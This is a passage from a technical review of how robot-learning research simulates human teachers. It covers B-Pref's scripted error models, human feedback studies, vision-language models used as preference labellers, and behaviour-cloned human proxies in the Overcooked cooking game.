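3. Otherwise it draws a preference at random from the Bradley-Terry model, giving more weight to recent moments.
4. With a small probability $\epsilon$, it reverses that preference by mistake.

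For step 3, the teacher replaces each segment's return in the Bradley-Terry formula with a weighted sum:

$$R_\gamma(\sigma) = \sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{H-t}\, r_t$$

where $H$ is the number of moments in the segment and $r_t$ is the task reward at moment $t$. When $\gamma$ is below 1, early moments count for less, as if the teacher mostly remembered how the clip ended. At B-Pref's setting of 0.9, the last seven moments of a 50-moment segment carry just over half the weight.

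Suppose the first clip earns rewards of 5, 4 and 3 over three moments and the second earns 2, 3 and 5, for returns of 12 and 10. Both thresholds are 1, $\beta$ is 1, $\gamma$ is 0.9 and $\epsilon$ is 0.1. The better clip earns more than 1, so the teacher doesn't skip the query, and the returns differ by 2, so it doesn't call a tie. The weighted returns are 10.65 and 9.32, which are closer together than 12 and 10 because the first clip's rewards fall while the second's rise. The formula gives the first clip a probability of 0.79, where unweighted returns would give 0.88. Allowing for mistakes lowers it again, to 0.9 × 0.79 + 0.1 × 0.21, or about 0.73.

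The program allows such combinations, but Lee and colleagues changed one setting at a time in their tests to isolate its effect.

| Teacher | Difference from the perfect oracle |
|---|---|
| Oracle | None |
| Stoc | Noisy preferences, $\beta = 1$ |
| Mistake | Reverses 10% of answers |
| Skip | Skip threshold above 0 |
| Equal | Equal threshold above 0 |
| Myopic | Recent moments count more, $\gamma = 0.9$ |

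(The paper's appendix gives the Mistake teacher an error rate of 0, which would make it a perfect oracle, so this is almost certainly a misprint.)

Rewards have different scales in different tasks, so the Skip and Equal teachers set their threshold at a tenth of the robot's current average reward per segment. When that average is 10, the threshold is 1 and the teacher can tell the two clips in the example apart. When the average reaches 40, the threshold is 4 and the same clips count as equal. The rationality constant is 1 on every task regardless of reward scale, so the Stoc teacher makes more errors on some tasks than on others.

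### Why some imperfect teachers did better

Each B-Pref teacher trained two learners on four simulated tasks. Two were walking tasks, one for a two-legged robot and one for a four-legged robot. In the other two, a robot arm had to press a button or sweep an object into a hole. One learner, PrefPPO, is Christiano and colleagues' method with a newer training algorithm. The other, PEBBLE, keeps the robot's past experience and rescores it whenever the reward model changes. Neither learner was given any information about which teacher it had. Lee and colleagues ran each combination ten times and averaged the middle half of the scores to limit the effect of unusually high or low ones.

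Both learners did fairly well with the Oracle, Skip and Equal teachers, but often did badly with Stoc and Mistake, which give wrong answers. On the four-legged robot, a hard task, the Skip and Equal teachers led to better results than the perfect Oracle.

A likely reason is that a tie shows the learner that two clips have similar returns, while a perfect oracle picks a winner even when they are nearly equal. Another B-Pref result suggests that ties are useful. PEBBLE did best on the four-legged robot when the queries were the pairs with the most uncertain predictions, even though the Equal teacher called more of those pairs ties. A person who answers "about the same" may therefore teach better than a program that always chooses, and an interface that forces a choice would lose this advantage.

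Results on the harm from wrong answers are harder to apply to people. The Mistake teacher reverses one answer in ten however obvious the right answer is, whereas people probably slip more often on close pairs. Many disagreements between people and scripts also come from consistent preferences rather than slips. In the Preference Transformer study, for example, the researchers followed a rule of marking down a walker for running on one leg. With enough answers, a learner can average out random reversals, but it will learn a consistent disagreement as part of the reward.

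Lee and colleagues also tried to counter mistakes by training PEBBLE on softened labels, which give the clearly preferred option 0.95 and the other 0.05. This is the same allowance for human error that Christiano and colleagues had made. Over five runs on the two-legged walker with the Mistake teacher, the gains were marginal.

### Errors in six types of feedback

B-Pref covers only comparisons. Metz and colleagues generated scores, comparisons, corrections, demonstrations and two kinds of description for ten simulated tasks. For the first kind of description, their program groups similar moments of behaviour and gives each group its average reward, as if a person had said how good it generally is to be in that situation. The second kind compares two such groups.

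They tried to make errors consistent across the six types of feedback by adding noise to the underlying reward values. A score gets random noise whose spread is a chosen fraction of the ten-point scale. A comparison reverses if the noise changes which of the two segments has the higher reward, which happens mostly when their rewards are close. Demonstrations get small random shifts in the recorded positions and actions.

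With error-free feedback, the two kinds of description generally trained the best robots. Descriptions also withstood noise better than most other types of feedback. Moderate noise sometimes improved the trained robot, particularly with corrections, even though it made the learned reward less accurate. Metz and colleagues suspect that noise stops the reward model from concentrating on pairs that are nearly equal, which would fit B-Pref's results with ties.

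The ranking of feedback types depends on how one equates their errors. A score that is one point too high and a demonstration that strays by a centimetre have no common unit, and the same person may be much worse at one than the other. Descriptions are the least human of the six feedback types, since nobody sorts a robot's movements into 10,000 groups and states the average reward of each. Metz and colleagues describe their noise assumptions as simple and suggest fitting them to data from people.

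### Thirty scripted users

People also want different things, which random errors around a single reward can't represent. In *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) simulated 30 users with different priorities. (They are not the group behind Preference Transformer.) Their method, PREC, sorts users into a few groups and trains one policy for each. A manufacturer would then have to check only a few policies for safety instead of one per customer.

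Each simulated user labels single clips as good or bad. For the hopper and the walker, each clip has scores from 0 to 1 for energy efficiency, stable posture and regular gait. Each user weights the three scores differently and calls a clip good if the weighted sum is above 0.5. For example, if a clip has scores of 0.4, 0.8 and 0.9, a user with weights of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4 gets 0.76 and calls it good. A user who cares mostly about energy, with weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, gets 0.49 and calls the same clip bad.

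To make the labels more like real people's, the researchers randomly drew one of B-Pref's five types of error for each label. This altered 16% of the labels at the lower setting and 28% at the higher one. On four simulated walking and running tasks, with 50 or 100 labels per user, PREC's policies generally satisfied the 30 users better than one shared policy or 30 separate ones did. This advantage largely remained when the labels contained errors.

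B-Pref's errors mean something different in the new setting. A B-Pref teacher skips a query because both clips are poor, whereas PREC's users lose labels at random. The noisy preferences use $\beta = 1$ on a scale that only runs from 0 to 1, so even a clip with perfect marks has only a 0.62 chance of a "good" label, and the worst possible clip has a 0.38 chance. With this type of error, the two users in the example would call the clip good with probabilities of 0.56 and 0.50, so their labels carry almost no information about how their priorities differ.

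The simulation draws the type of error separately for each label, so no simulated user is consistently short-sighted or careless. Independent errors tend to cancel when a method pools the labels of similar users, as PREC does, but an error that many people share would not. For example, most viewers may be unable to see how much energy a gait uses.

Lee and colleagues wanted teachers more realistic than a perfect oracle, but their experiments measured robustness, and they warned that the individual errors may not match real human behaviour. Five years later, Kim and colleagues used the same errors to make scripted users more realistic, and said that other researchers do this to make such studies more credible. Neither paper measured how often people make these errors. PREC may well work with people, but tests with added noise are weak evidence that it does, and its designers left testing with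 real users to future work.

### Taking the settings from people

Huang and colleagues studied the behaviour of actual teachers to find realistic settings. They first reviewed 18 papers on robots that learn from feedback, 13 from three robotics conferences between 2020 and 2022 and five they considered foundational. Three papers used only simulated feedback, five used only people, and ten used both. Most of the scripted teachers were perfect oracles. Eleven papers acknowledged that people give feedback differently, but each discussed only one or two of the differences.

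From this and other literature, Huang and colleagues chose five attributes for a teacher who approves or disapproves of a robot's actions.

| Attribute | Definition |
|---|---|
| Frequency | Share of the robot's actions that receive feedback |
| Delay | Average time from the start of the latest action to the feedback |
| Strictness | How good an action has to be, compared with the alternatives, to earn approval |
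| Bias | ½ + ½ × (share of actions approved − share of actions that were optimal) |
| Accuracy | Share of all actions that receive correct feedback |

They then altered a perfect oracle one attribute at a time and had it train a simulated taxi to pick up and drop off a passenger. Each setting had five runs of 2,000 episodes. The taxi learned more slowly when feedback was rarer, later or less accurate. As the oracle became less strict, the results worsened until the taxi could no longer learn the task. Bias mattered little after the first 250 episodes, except when the oracle never disapproved of anything.

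For the human study, 24 people from a university campus watched a real robot arm try to lower a plastic cup over a small robot. They pressed one button to approve and another to disapprove. The arm replayed recorded attempts, so it did not learn from their feedback. Each participant then moved five sliders until a scripted teacher seemed to give feedback the way they had. The researchers excluded two people who hadn't followed the instructions and compared the other 22 participants' slider settings with how they had actually given feedback.

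About half the participants left some actions without feedback, all of them needed time to react, and nine in ten leaned slightly towards approval. They often described themselves differently. Seven put their delay at a hundredth of a second or less, which is faster than anyone can react, and eight put their accuracy at 99% or more.

The slider settings correlated significantly with behaviour only for bias (rank correlation 0.63, p = 0.002). The correlation was 0.33 for accuracy, −0.15 for delay and −0.01 for strictness. The researchers left frequency out of this test because its slider went no lower than one response per action and some participants had wanted a lower setting. With 22 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.42 to be significant, so people may have some idea of their own accuracy that this study was too small to detect.

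Measuring behaviour directly therefore seems a better way to set a simulator than asking people to describe it, but some of the measures have faults. The published formula for strictness is

$$\text{strictness} = \frac{1}{2}\Big(\underset{\text{approved}}{\operatorname{mean}}\; r_i \;+\; \underset{\text{disapproved}}{\operatorname{mean}}\,(1 - r_i)\Big)$$

where $r_i$ ranks the robot's action from 0 for the worst available to 1 for the best. The arm had five possible actions. If all five occur equally often, a teacher who approves only the best action has a strictness of (1 + 0.625)/2, or about 0.81. A very lenient teacher who disapproves only of the worst action has exactly the same value. The formula measures how well feedback separates good actions from bad ones, which may be why it had no relation to the strictness that people chose with the slider.

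Accuracy also depends on frequency, because silence counts as a failure. A teacher who responds to half the actions can't score above 0.5, even if every response is right. A simulator that uses both values as independent settings could penalise the same silence twice.

### When a hint looks like a mistake

B-Pref's teachers and the five-attribute teacher only judge what the robot has already done. *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal, 2006) found that people also use rewards to suggest what the robot should do next. In the study, 18 participants taught Sophie, a simulated robot in a kitchen, to bake a cake. They could use a mouse to send a reward between −1 and 1 at any time, and could click on an object to show that the reward was about it. The instructions described these rewards as feedback.

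Fifteen of the 18 rewarded the bowl or the tray while it was empty on the shelf in front of Sophie. An empty bowl on a shelf is not an achievement, so the reward most plausibly meant "use this next". The learning program could not interpret such a hint and treated it as a reward for the current state of the kitchen.

A simulator fitted to this behaviour would probably count the hint as a mistake. In the five-attribute model, approval after a poor action lowers the teacher's accuracy, even if the person was pointing to a good next step. A scripted teacher with the same accuracy would give random wrong answers where the person had given useful information. It would be harder to learn from than the person, at least for a learner that could understand hints.

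Participants also changed how they taught. The number of rewards per action rose over the first three quarters of training, although Thomaz and colleagues had expected it to fall. In interviews, people said they gave more feedback once they realised it was helping. Many stopped clicking on particular objects when they noticed it made no difference. A scripted teacher that gives feedback at a constant frequency could match a person's average without reproducing either change.

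On average, 70% of a participant's rewards were positive, and most people already favoured praise in the first quarter, well before Sophie was behaving correctly. Huang and colleagues found a similar tendency 18 years later with a real robot arm. One of their participants also reported tolerating failed catches at first, then disapproving more often to push the robot to catch faster. Their model can't represent this change in standards because it describes only differences between people. B-Pref's thresholds rise as the robot improves, but only in proportion to its returns.

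Hints are probably less of a problem for preference queries, since a person who can only choose between two finished clips has little room to suggest a next step. Despite the hints, all but one of the participants taught Sophie the kitchen task. The changes over time are more relevant to preference queries, because a person who answers hundreds of them also watches the robot improve.

### Same goal, different partial credit

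Teachers who share a goal and make no mistakes can still get very different results. In *When Teaching A Robot, People Employ Different Feedback Strategies* (Georgiou, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 36 people sat with a robot and scored it from 1 to 10 as it played the card game Set. The robot had to find the only valid set on the board, meaning three cards that are all the same or all different on each of four features (number, shape, colour and fill). A wrong choice can be partly right because it includes one or two cards from the solution, or because it satisfies the rule on some of the features.

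Every participant saw the robot make the same 34 choices, in an order that varied by board. People nearly always gave full marks for a correct set, but they differed in how they gave partial credit. The researchers fitted a linear formula to each person's scores and found that seven people gave significant credit only for features, nine only for cards from the solution, and 20 for both.

Georgiou and colleagues then used each person's formula to label ten million simulated boards and trained a neural network on the labels. On 1,000 new boards, the networks found the correct set between 3.2% and 100% of the time, averaging 62.9%. Each board had eight cards, giving 56 possible choices, so guessing would succeed 1.8% of the time. Teachers who knew more about machine learning, AI or the game did not have significantly more effective strategies.

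These labels contained no random errors, so the difference must come from the strategies or from luck in training. One plausible explanation is that a network can check the features from the three chosen cards alone, but has to solve the whole board to determine how many of those cards belong to the solution. Another kind of learner might be less sensitive to the choice of strategy.

None of B-Pref's settings can produce this variation, because all its teachers start from the same reward and differ only in how they turn it into answers. Two people who agree about success but divide partial credit differently have different rewards for failure. Early in training, the robot mostly fails, so it learns from the rewards for failure.

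### Invented settings or fitted ones?

Invented errors are good for finding weaknesses. If a learner fails when one answer in ten is wrong, its designers should know this before they recruit anybody. Such tests would be more useful if researchers increased each type of error until the learner failed and published the level at which it did, since others could compare that level with error rates measured in people. A learner's success is less informative because it shows only that the learner tolerates particular errors in particular amounts, and B-Pref's errors don't include rewarding an empty bowl.

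Settings fitted to data from people aren't invented, but they describe one group doing one task. Huang and colleagues' participants were between 18 and 34, and the arm they judged made a new move about every 1.2 seconds. A slower arm might have given them time to respond to more of its actions. Georgiou and colleagues' formulas depend on 34 scores per person and use two kinds of partial credit that have no meaning outside Set. The formulas account for 84% of the variation in people's scores on average, but a learner might still perform differently when taught by the formula than by the person.

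Neither study directly checked a simulator against people by training a learner with both a fitted teacher and the person it imitates. For their taxi experiment, Huang and colleagues chose a range of values instead of using values from their participants. Their measurements can still rule out some settings. All 22 participants took time to react, so a teacher with no delay is outside the group's range, whatever the right average delay may be.

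## Can a vision-language model stand in for the human teacher?

A scripted teacher needs a task reward to compute its answers, even if it makes human-like errors. A vision-language model (VLM), which takes images or video together with text, needs only a text description of the task, so it can compare attempts at a task for which nobody has written a reward.

Researchers can use a VLM in place of people for two purposes, which are easy to confuse. One is to get cheap training labels, which are good enough if the robot learns the task from them. The other is to estimate, in an experiment, how well a learning method would work with human teachers. For that, the VLM's labels need to be wrong about as often as people's, and on the same kinds of clips.

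Accuracy alone can't show that a VLM suits the second use. Suppose a VLM and a person each pick the better of two clips 80% of the time. If they make the same mistakes, they agree on every pair. If their mistakes are independent, they agree on 68% of pairs (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), and if they never err on the same pair, they agree on 60%. A learner could therefore do well with the VLM and badly with the person, or the reverse.

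### From two pictures to a reward

In 2024, a method called RL-VLM-F replaced the human labeller with a general-purpose VLM. Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, describe that method and build on it. Their version works as follows:

1. The robot acts, and the program stores pictures of what happens.
2. The program draws two pictures at random and puts them in a prompt together with the goal, for instance opening a drawer.
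3. The prompt asks the VLM to describe what the pictures have in common, then how they differ with respect to the goal, and finally to choose the first, the second or "no preference".
4. The program reads the choice from the VLM's text and stores the labelled pair.
5. It fits a reward model to the stored labels with the Bradley-Terry model and the cross-entropy loss, as it would with human answers.

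The robot then trains on the result, and the cycle repeats with new pictures. RL-VLM-F used a second call to a language model to turn the VLM's text into a label. Müller and Kudenko leave out the second call to save computation, which may reduce accuracy.

Two details of this procedure limit what the robot can learn. A "no preference" answer adds nothing to the published loss, so the learner doesn't get the information that B-Pref's learners got from ties. Each "clip" is a single picture, which can show how far a drawer is open but not whether the robot pulled it gently or yanked it.

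Later systems keep most of this loop but change the labeller, have people answer some of the questions, or use the learned score differently.

### A model trained to compare attempts

In *VLP*, Liu, Bai and colleagues (2025) trained a small model specifically to compare robot videos. They used Meta-World, a benchmark of 50 simulated robot-arm tasks, and recorded attempts at three levels of quality for each task. In expert attempts, a hand-written program completed the task. In medium attempts, the same program stopped after half of the task's stages, for example after grasping a drawer handle but before pulling it. In random attempts, the arm moved at random.

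These recordings supply preferences without human labels. When both videos show the instructed task, the model learns to prefer the higher-grade attempt. When both show the same task but the instruction is for another, it learns to rate them equally. When the videos show different tasks, it learns to prefer the one that matches the instruction, even if that one shows random movement and the other shows an expert.

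VLP was trained on 45 tasks, and its labels were 97.4% accurate on the other five. The labels were checked against those of a scripted teacher that used the task reward, so this figure doesn't measure agreement with people. The pairs may also have been fairly easy to judge. Liu and colleagues automatically sorted the recordings of each task into two groups and drew the clips for comparison from both, which probably left few near-ties.

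They tested several older models, including LIV, on the same tasks. These models score how well a picture matches a text, and the program prefers the clip with the higher total. The VLM-RM method can also correct its scores using a neutral text, such as "door" for the goal "close door". The table shows the percentage of labels that matched the script, where guessing would give 50%.

| Task | VLP | LIV | VLM-RM, no correction | VLM-RM, full correction |
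|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press a button | 93 | 62 | 62 | 41 |
| Close a door | 100 | 97 | 59 | 10 |
| Close a drawer | 96 | 39 | 65 | 58 |
| Close a faucet | 100 | 97 | 25 | 65 |
| Open a window | 98 | 16 | 88 | 16 |

LIV matched the script on 97% of the door pairs but only 16% of the window pairs. The window result is far below chance, so LIV was consistently ranking the wrong clip higher, and collecting more of its labels would only reinforce the error.

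Liu and colleagues then trained robots on 100 labels per task, with five runs. With IQL, the average success rate was 71.0% with VLP's labels and 62.9% with the script's. On the button task, VLP disagreed with the script on only seven pairs in 100, yet the success rate was 90.1% with VLP's labels and 72.6% with the script's. The researchers suspect that the task reward doesn't represent the goal accurately. If they are right, some of the answers counted as VLP's mistakes were better than the script's.

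On the faucet task, uncorrected VLM-RM labels matched the script on only a quarter of the pairs, but robots trained on them succeeded in 57.3% of attempts, compared with 51.1% for robots trained on labels that matched it perfectly. Both averages had a spread of about seven points, so the difference could be chance. Still, if labels mattered much on this task, robots trained on mostly reversed ones should have done much worse. These robots learned from recordings, and Luu and colleagues had already shown with their zero-reward robots how well such robots can do without knowing the goal. So even when researchers want only useful training labels, label accuracy is a poor substitute for testing the robot, and an offline test can hide bad labels.

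### Sending doubtful pairs to people

*Preference VLM* (Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues, 2025) combined LIV's labels with human ones. Robots trained on LIV's labels alone had no meaningful success on the paper's five Meta-World tasks. Liu and colleagues' table suggests one reason, since LIV did badly there on two of the same tasks, closing a drawer and opening a window. However, the two papers used different clips and wordings.

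PrefVLM compares each VLM label with the reward model's prediction. If the reward model gives the label a reasonably high probability, PrefVLM keeps it, and if the probability is below 0.001, PrefVLM reverses the label. It treats the pairs in between as uncertain and sends a random sample of them to a person, whose answers are used to train the reward model and adjust the VLM.

PEBBLE learns only from human labels. With 1,000 human labels per run, PrefVLM did about as well as PEBBLE did with 2,000. When the VLM had already adapted to a similar task, such as closing a window before learning to open one, 500 labels were enough.

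The paper doesn't report label accuracy or who supplied the "human" labels. Comparing PrefVLM at 1,000 labels with PEBBLE at 1,000 and 2,000, on five tasks with five runs each, requires about 100,000 labels, and the paper describes no participants, so the labels probably came from a script. In that case, the result shows that a learner needs fewer correct answers when it also has VLM labels, but not that people could correctly answer the selected questions, which may be harder than average.

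The selection rule can also miss consistent errors. The reward model learns mostly from the VLM's labels, so if the VLM keeps making the same mistake, the reward model will probably learn it too. The program then keeps the wrong labels and never sends those pairs to a person. Ghosh and colleagues found that filtering didn't fix the VLM's labels without human answers, and they think it amplified the errors.

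### When wrong labels do less harm

RL-VLM-F uses the learned score directly as the reward, so a robot may exploit any behaviour that the VLM overrates. Müller and Kudenko avoid this by using the score only for potential shaping, the kind of bonus that EPIC cancels when it compares two rewards. Write $\Phi(s)$ for the learned score of situation $s$, and $\gamma$ for the discount factor. Moving from $s_t$ to $s_{t+1}$ earns a bonus of $\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$ on top of the ordinary reward. Over a whole episode, the discounted bonuses add up to

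$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\big[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

because every term in between cancels. The method sets the score of the final situation to zero, which leaves $-\Phi(s_0)$, and this is the same whatever the robot does after the start. Wrong labels therefore can't change which behaviour is best. The method also keeps $\Phi$ below 0.9, while reaching the goal earns 1, so the last step always earns more than 0.1.

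This let Müller and Kudenko use a small, cheap VLM. They report that its labels sped up learning in Meta-World and in a simulated kitchen, even though the labels were less accurate than a large model's would be. A training loss designed for noisy labels did not improve learning further. One possible explanation is that the VLM's errors are consistent rather than random.

The protection depends on a reward for reaching the goal, which somebody has to write first. A VLM used this way only gives hints about a goal that is already defined, so it doesn't replace a teacher who has to convey the goal. The proof also covers only the best possible behaviour, so a misleading bonus could still make the robot take longer to find it.

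### One reward model for many robots

The methods above fit a new reward model or score for each task. *ROBOMETER* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a single VLM to score many robots and tasks, using more than a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot. The VLM predicts progress at each frame and, given two recordings, predicts which one follows the instruction better.

The preferences come from the recordings, so nobody had to compare clips. Some comparisons pair a success with a failure at the same task, and others pair a recording that matches the instruction with one of a different task. In a third kind, the program plays part of a successful recording backwards and labels the result as the worse attempt.

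Liang and colleagues tested whether Robometer's scores put failed, suboptimal and successful attempts in the right order in scenes that were not in its training data. They used Kendall's tau, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. Robometer reached 0.64 in the paper's table and 0.66 in its text. If there are no ties, 0.64 means that 82% of pairs were in the right order. The two RoboReward models reached 0.50 and 0.47. The test only compares attempts across these three levels of outcome, so a high value doesn't show that a model shares anyone's preference between two successful attempts.

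The same tests support Tian and colleagues' objection to value-order correlation, which checks only whether predicted values rise during a successful video. A version of Robometer trained only to predict progress scored 0.93 on that measure, against 0.94 for the full model, but its Kendall's tau was only 0.31. Adding preferences raised this to 0.54, and adding failed attempts raised it to 0.64.

Liang and colleagues also trained a real robot arm with the model's rewards. On one task, its success rate, measured over 20 evaluation attempts, rose from 20% to 85%, compared with 55% when RoboReward supplied the rewards. RoboReward often gave the maximum reward when the arm picked up the wrong object. These success rates are better evidence for using a VLM as a source of training labels than any accuracy figure, because they measure whether the robot could do the task after training.

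### GPT-5 and five people

In *DAPPER*, Kadokawa, Frey and colleagues (2025) tested both people and a VLM on one kind of task, in which a simulated four-legged robot had to walk with its body level and 45 centimetres above the ground. Five people watched a reference video of this posture, then decided which of two other videos was closer to it or answered "can't decide". Each person judged the same 105 pairs.

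When the two videos were almost equally close to the target posture, people couldn't decide about 60% of the time. When they did choose, they were right more than 80% of the time at every level of difficulty, as judged by a formula that measures distance from the target. The formula rates a body 9 centimetres too high as worse than one tilted by 4 degrees, so a person who minds the tilt more would count as mistaken.

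For the VLM test, Kadokawa and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-5 three still frames from each video. They prompted it to estimate tilt and height in each frame and to answer "can't decide" unless a statistical test found a difference. They added the test because they consider VLMs overconfident and unlikely to choose "can't decide", though they don't report how often GPT-5 chose it without the test. The table compares the usual way of choosing pairs, from a single policy, with their own method, which looks for pairs that are easy to tell apart. The reference is apparently the same target posture.

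| How the pairs were chosen | "Can't decide" | Accuracy of the labels |
|---|---|---|
| From a single policy | 46.9% | 61.9% |
| From different policies, for easy comparison | 23.6% | 84.7% |

The labeller and the task were the same in both rows, but accuracy differed by 23 points. (It also varied by 13 to 15 points between runs.) Accuracy therefore depends on the pairs being labelled as much as on the VLM, so comparing VLP's 97.4% with GPT-5's 61.9% doesn't show which is the better labeller.

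With the easier pairs, the robot learned the posture from GPT-5's labels even though about 15% of them were wrong. The labels were therefore useful for training, but the test shows much less about whether GPT-5 behaves like a person. Its 61.9% isn't directly comparable with the people's 80%, because they judged different pairs and the people watched moving video. GPT-5 also declined to answer because of a rule in the prompt, so the pairs it skipped may not be the ones people find hard. Kadokawa and colleagues already had five human answers for each of 105 pairs. Giving GPT-5 those pairs would have shown whether it hesitated and erred where people did.

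### How a VLM's mistakes may differ from a person's

The wording of a task affects a VLM's labels, but it may affect a person's differently. VLP's accuracy fell slightly, to 95.8%, when short unfamiliar phrases replaced the usual instructions. It was 97.0% whether the instruction named the object's colour correctly or incorrectly. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that the model generalises well. But a person told to close the red drawer and shown a green one might ask which drawer was meant. In a scene with drawers of both colours, ignoring the colour could lead to the wrong label.

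When one prompt contains both pictures, the model's answer may also depend on which comes first. Experimenters can check this by swapping the pictures and asking again. VLP and PrefVLM score each clip separately, so order has no effect on them. Liang and colleagues shuffled the positions of the better and worse video in their rewound pairs, which should stop Robometer from learning to favour one position.

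Fine motion is probably a larger problem. GPT-5 received frames one second apart, but the legs of the robot in that study complete a cycle in half a second or less. Three such frames may show the body's height, but they can't show the rhythm of its steps. A VLM with so few frames could easily miss the one-legged running that Kim and colleagues marked down. More frames would help with gait, but not with contact forces or the firmness of a grip, which Liang and colleagues point out their model can't access directly. People judging the same video can't either, so the VLM may resemble them in this respect.

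A vote can remove most of a crowd's random errors, but a VLM's errors tend to repeat. A VLM that misinterprets "open the window" will probably do so on every pair, as LIV seems to have done, so a vote among its own answers wouldn't correct the error. Using several unrelated VLMs might help, as long as they don't share the same weakness.

A VLM also doesn't get tired or bored, so a method that asks 20,000 tedious questions may do well with a VLM and badly with people. And a single VLM with a fixed prompt doesn't reproduce the differences between people's tastes.

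### Cost and changing versions

The time a VLM saves depends on how many answers the learner needs. PrefVLM allows up to 30,000 labels per run, which would take a person about 42 hours at five seconds each. But in Kadokawa and colleagues' experiments, the learner asked ten questions per round and a person needed about seven seconds to answer each one. Answering therefore took about 70 seconds of a 13- to 14-minute round, most of which went to training the robot. A VLM would hardly shorten that experiment, though nobody would have to wait between rounds for more questions. Large VLMs also cost money to run, and Müller and Kudenko chose a small one because they considered repeated calls to a large one too expensive.

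A VLM is attractive for comparing algorithms because it can judge the new clips that every run produces, as easily for ten runs as for one. Its answers are repeatable only if the whole labelling procedure stays fixed, including the model, the prompt, the camera angle, the choice of frames and the rule for "can't decide". RL-VLM-F used Gemini Pro and GPT-4V. Repeating its experiments with newer models changes the teacher, so a better score may reflect better labels instead of a better learning method.

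Liang and colleagues released Robometer's weights, the numbers that define the trained model, so other laboratories can run the same version. Researchers who use a model on a company's servers can't guarantee this, but they can publish the labels they collected, which is enough to repeat an offline test. However, a robot that learns by practising produces new clips, and if the company withdraws the model, nobody can get the original teacher's labels for them.

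## Can a model cloned from human behaviour stand in for a human partner?

A VLM can compare finished clips, but some robots have to work alongside a person, handing over tools or sharing a kitchen. Testing these robots without people requires a stand-in that can both judge and act. This is usually a human proxy, a model that imitates recorded human actions. Nearly all the evidence about human proxies comes from a cooking game with simulated cooks, so it applies only indirectly to physical robots.

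### Copying people's moves

Researchers usually build a human proxy by behaviour cloning, which treats imitation as ordinary supervised learning. They record people at a task and store each moment as a pair, the situation $s_t$ and the action $a_t$ that the person took. A network $\pi_\theta$ then gives every possible action a probability, and training reduces the same cross-entropy loss as for a reward model, with recorded actions in place of a teacher's answers:

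$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_t \ln \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

The method needs neither a reward function nor a theory of why people act as they do.

*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) introduced the test that most later work uses, a simplified version of the video game Overcooked in which two cooks share a kitchen. The cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps, put the soup in a dish and deliver it, which earns both cooks 20 points. The five kitchens pose different problems. In Coordination Ring, the cooks have to get past each other in a ring-shaped corridor, and in Counter Circuit they save time by passing onions across a counter.

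Carroll and colleagues recorded pairs of people playing on Amazon Mechanical Turk and kept 12 to 17 games per kitchen, after removing incomplete and very poor ones. They split these games at random into two groups and trained a clone on each. The agent practised with one clone, and the other, the held-out proxy, took the human's place in the test. This meant an agent couldn't score well just by memorising its practice partner's quirks.

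### The first comparison with people

The researchers compared agents trained with a clone, with copies of themselves (self-play), or with a small population of other agents. The self-play and population agents did very well with agents like themselves but much worse with the held-out proxy. The clone-trained agent did clearly better with the proxy, coming closer to the score of an agent trained with the proxy itself.

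Sixty people then each played all five kitchens with one type of agent. The clone-trained agent scored significantly higher overall than both rivals. It led in three kitchens and was about level with the better rival in the other two. It had therefore come first with both the proxy and real people, but its lead was smaller with people. Carroll and colleagues suspect that people narrowed the gap by adapting, whereas the clone can't learn during a game. In one kitchen, for example, the self-play agent kept to a single delivery route even when somebody stood in the way, and people learned to stand elsewhere.

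The two tests used slightly different agents, because the researchers improved the training settings after the user study and updated only the simulated results. They also excluded 41 human games. In many games, participants had mostly watched the agent or got in its way, apparently to see what would make it fail. With the excluded games included, the lead over self-play was not quite significant (p = 0.06). The clones were trained on games between two people, so their data include nobody testing a robot's limits, which real users may well do.

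### How a small error grows

A clone's mistake changes the situation it faces next. Suppose a clone makes one move in 1,000 that no recorded player would make, and never recovers because it has no examples of what to do from there. In a game of 400 steps, it would spend about 70 steps on average in unfamiliar situations, compared with less than one for a player who corrected every mistake immediately. This is a worst case, since many mistakes in a kitchen are harmless.

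Even a perfect copy can have the same problem if it plays with an agent that has unusual habits. The recorded people all played with other people, so such an agent will take the copy into situations that its data don't cover.

Carroll and colleagues' clones sometimes got stuck repeating an action, such as walking into each other. The researchers added a rule that made a clone act at random after three or more steps in the same place. As far as they could tell, the rule had no other significant effect, but it didn't come from the human data. In another experiment, they removed all randomness from two clones made from the same pool of recorded games, so that a planning program could predict them. When the program planned for one clone and then played with the other, the pair often fell into a loop that lasted for the rest of the game and earned little or nothing.

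### Tests written by hand

An average score can hide such failures. Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, borrowed unit tests from software engineering, where a programmer pairs an awkward input with the correct output. Each of their tests puts an agent in a kitchen situation, such as a finished soup on the counter or a partner blocking the onions, and checks whether the agent makes the obvious right response in time. In the memory tests, the partner stands still or moves at random, and the agent has to notice this and take over the partner's work.

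The researchers also ran the tests on clones and on a hand-written model of a player. This model chooses from a list of tasks and has human-like limits, such as pauses and short-sighted planning, which they fitted to recorded games.

| Measure | Clone | Hand-written model |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual kitchen situations passed | 21% | 81% |
| Awkward partners passed | 45% | 74% |
| Memory tests passed | 29% | 53% |
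| Average game score | 71.8 | 77.7 |

The game scores differ by only 8%, but the clone failed almost four in five tests of unusual situations. Knott and colleagues give no pass rates for people, so these figures don't directly measure how much the clone differs from a person. However, most people would presumably pass a test that involves picking up a finished soup.

The tests also led to different conclusions about training methods than the average score did. When agents began their practice games from situations in recorded human games, they generally passed more tests, but their average score stayed the same or fell. Practising with a mixture of clones and hand-written partners raised the average score and left the pass rate about the same. Knott and colleagues think the score rose because the evaluation used the same kind of mixture as partners, a circularity that arises when the learner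 and the test share one model of people.

Hand-written tests only catch failures that somebody has thought of. Knott and colleagues added to their tests by playing against trained agents and looking for odd behaviour. No agent they trained scored above 65%, and they stress that even a perfect score wouldn't prove an agent robust.

### The average player doesn't exist

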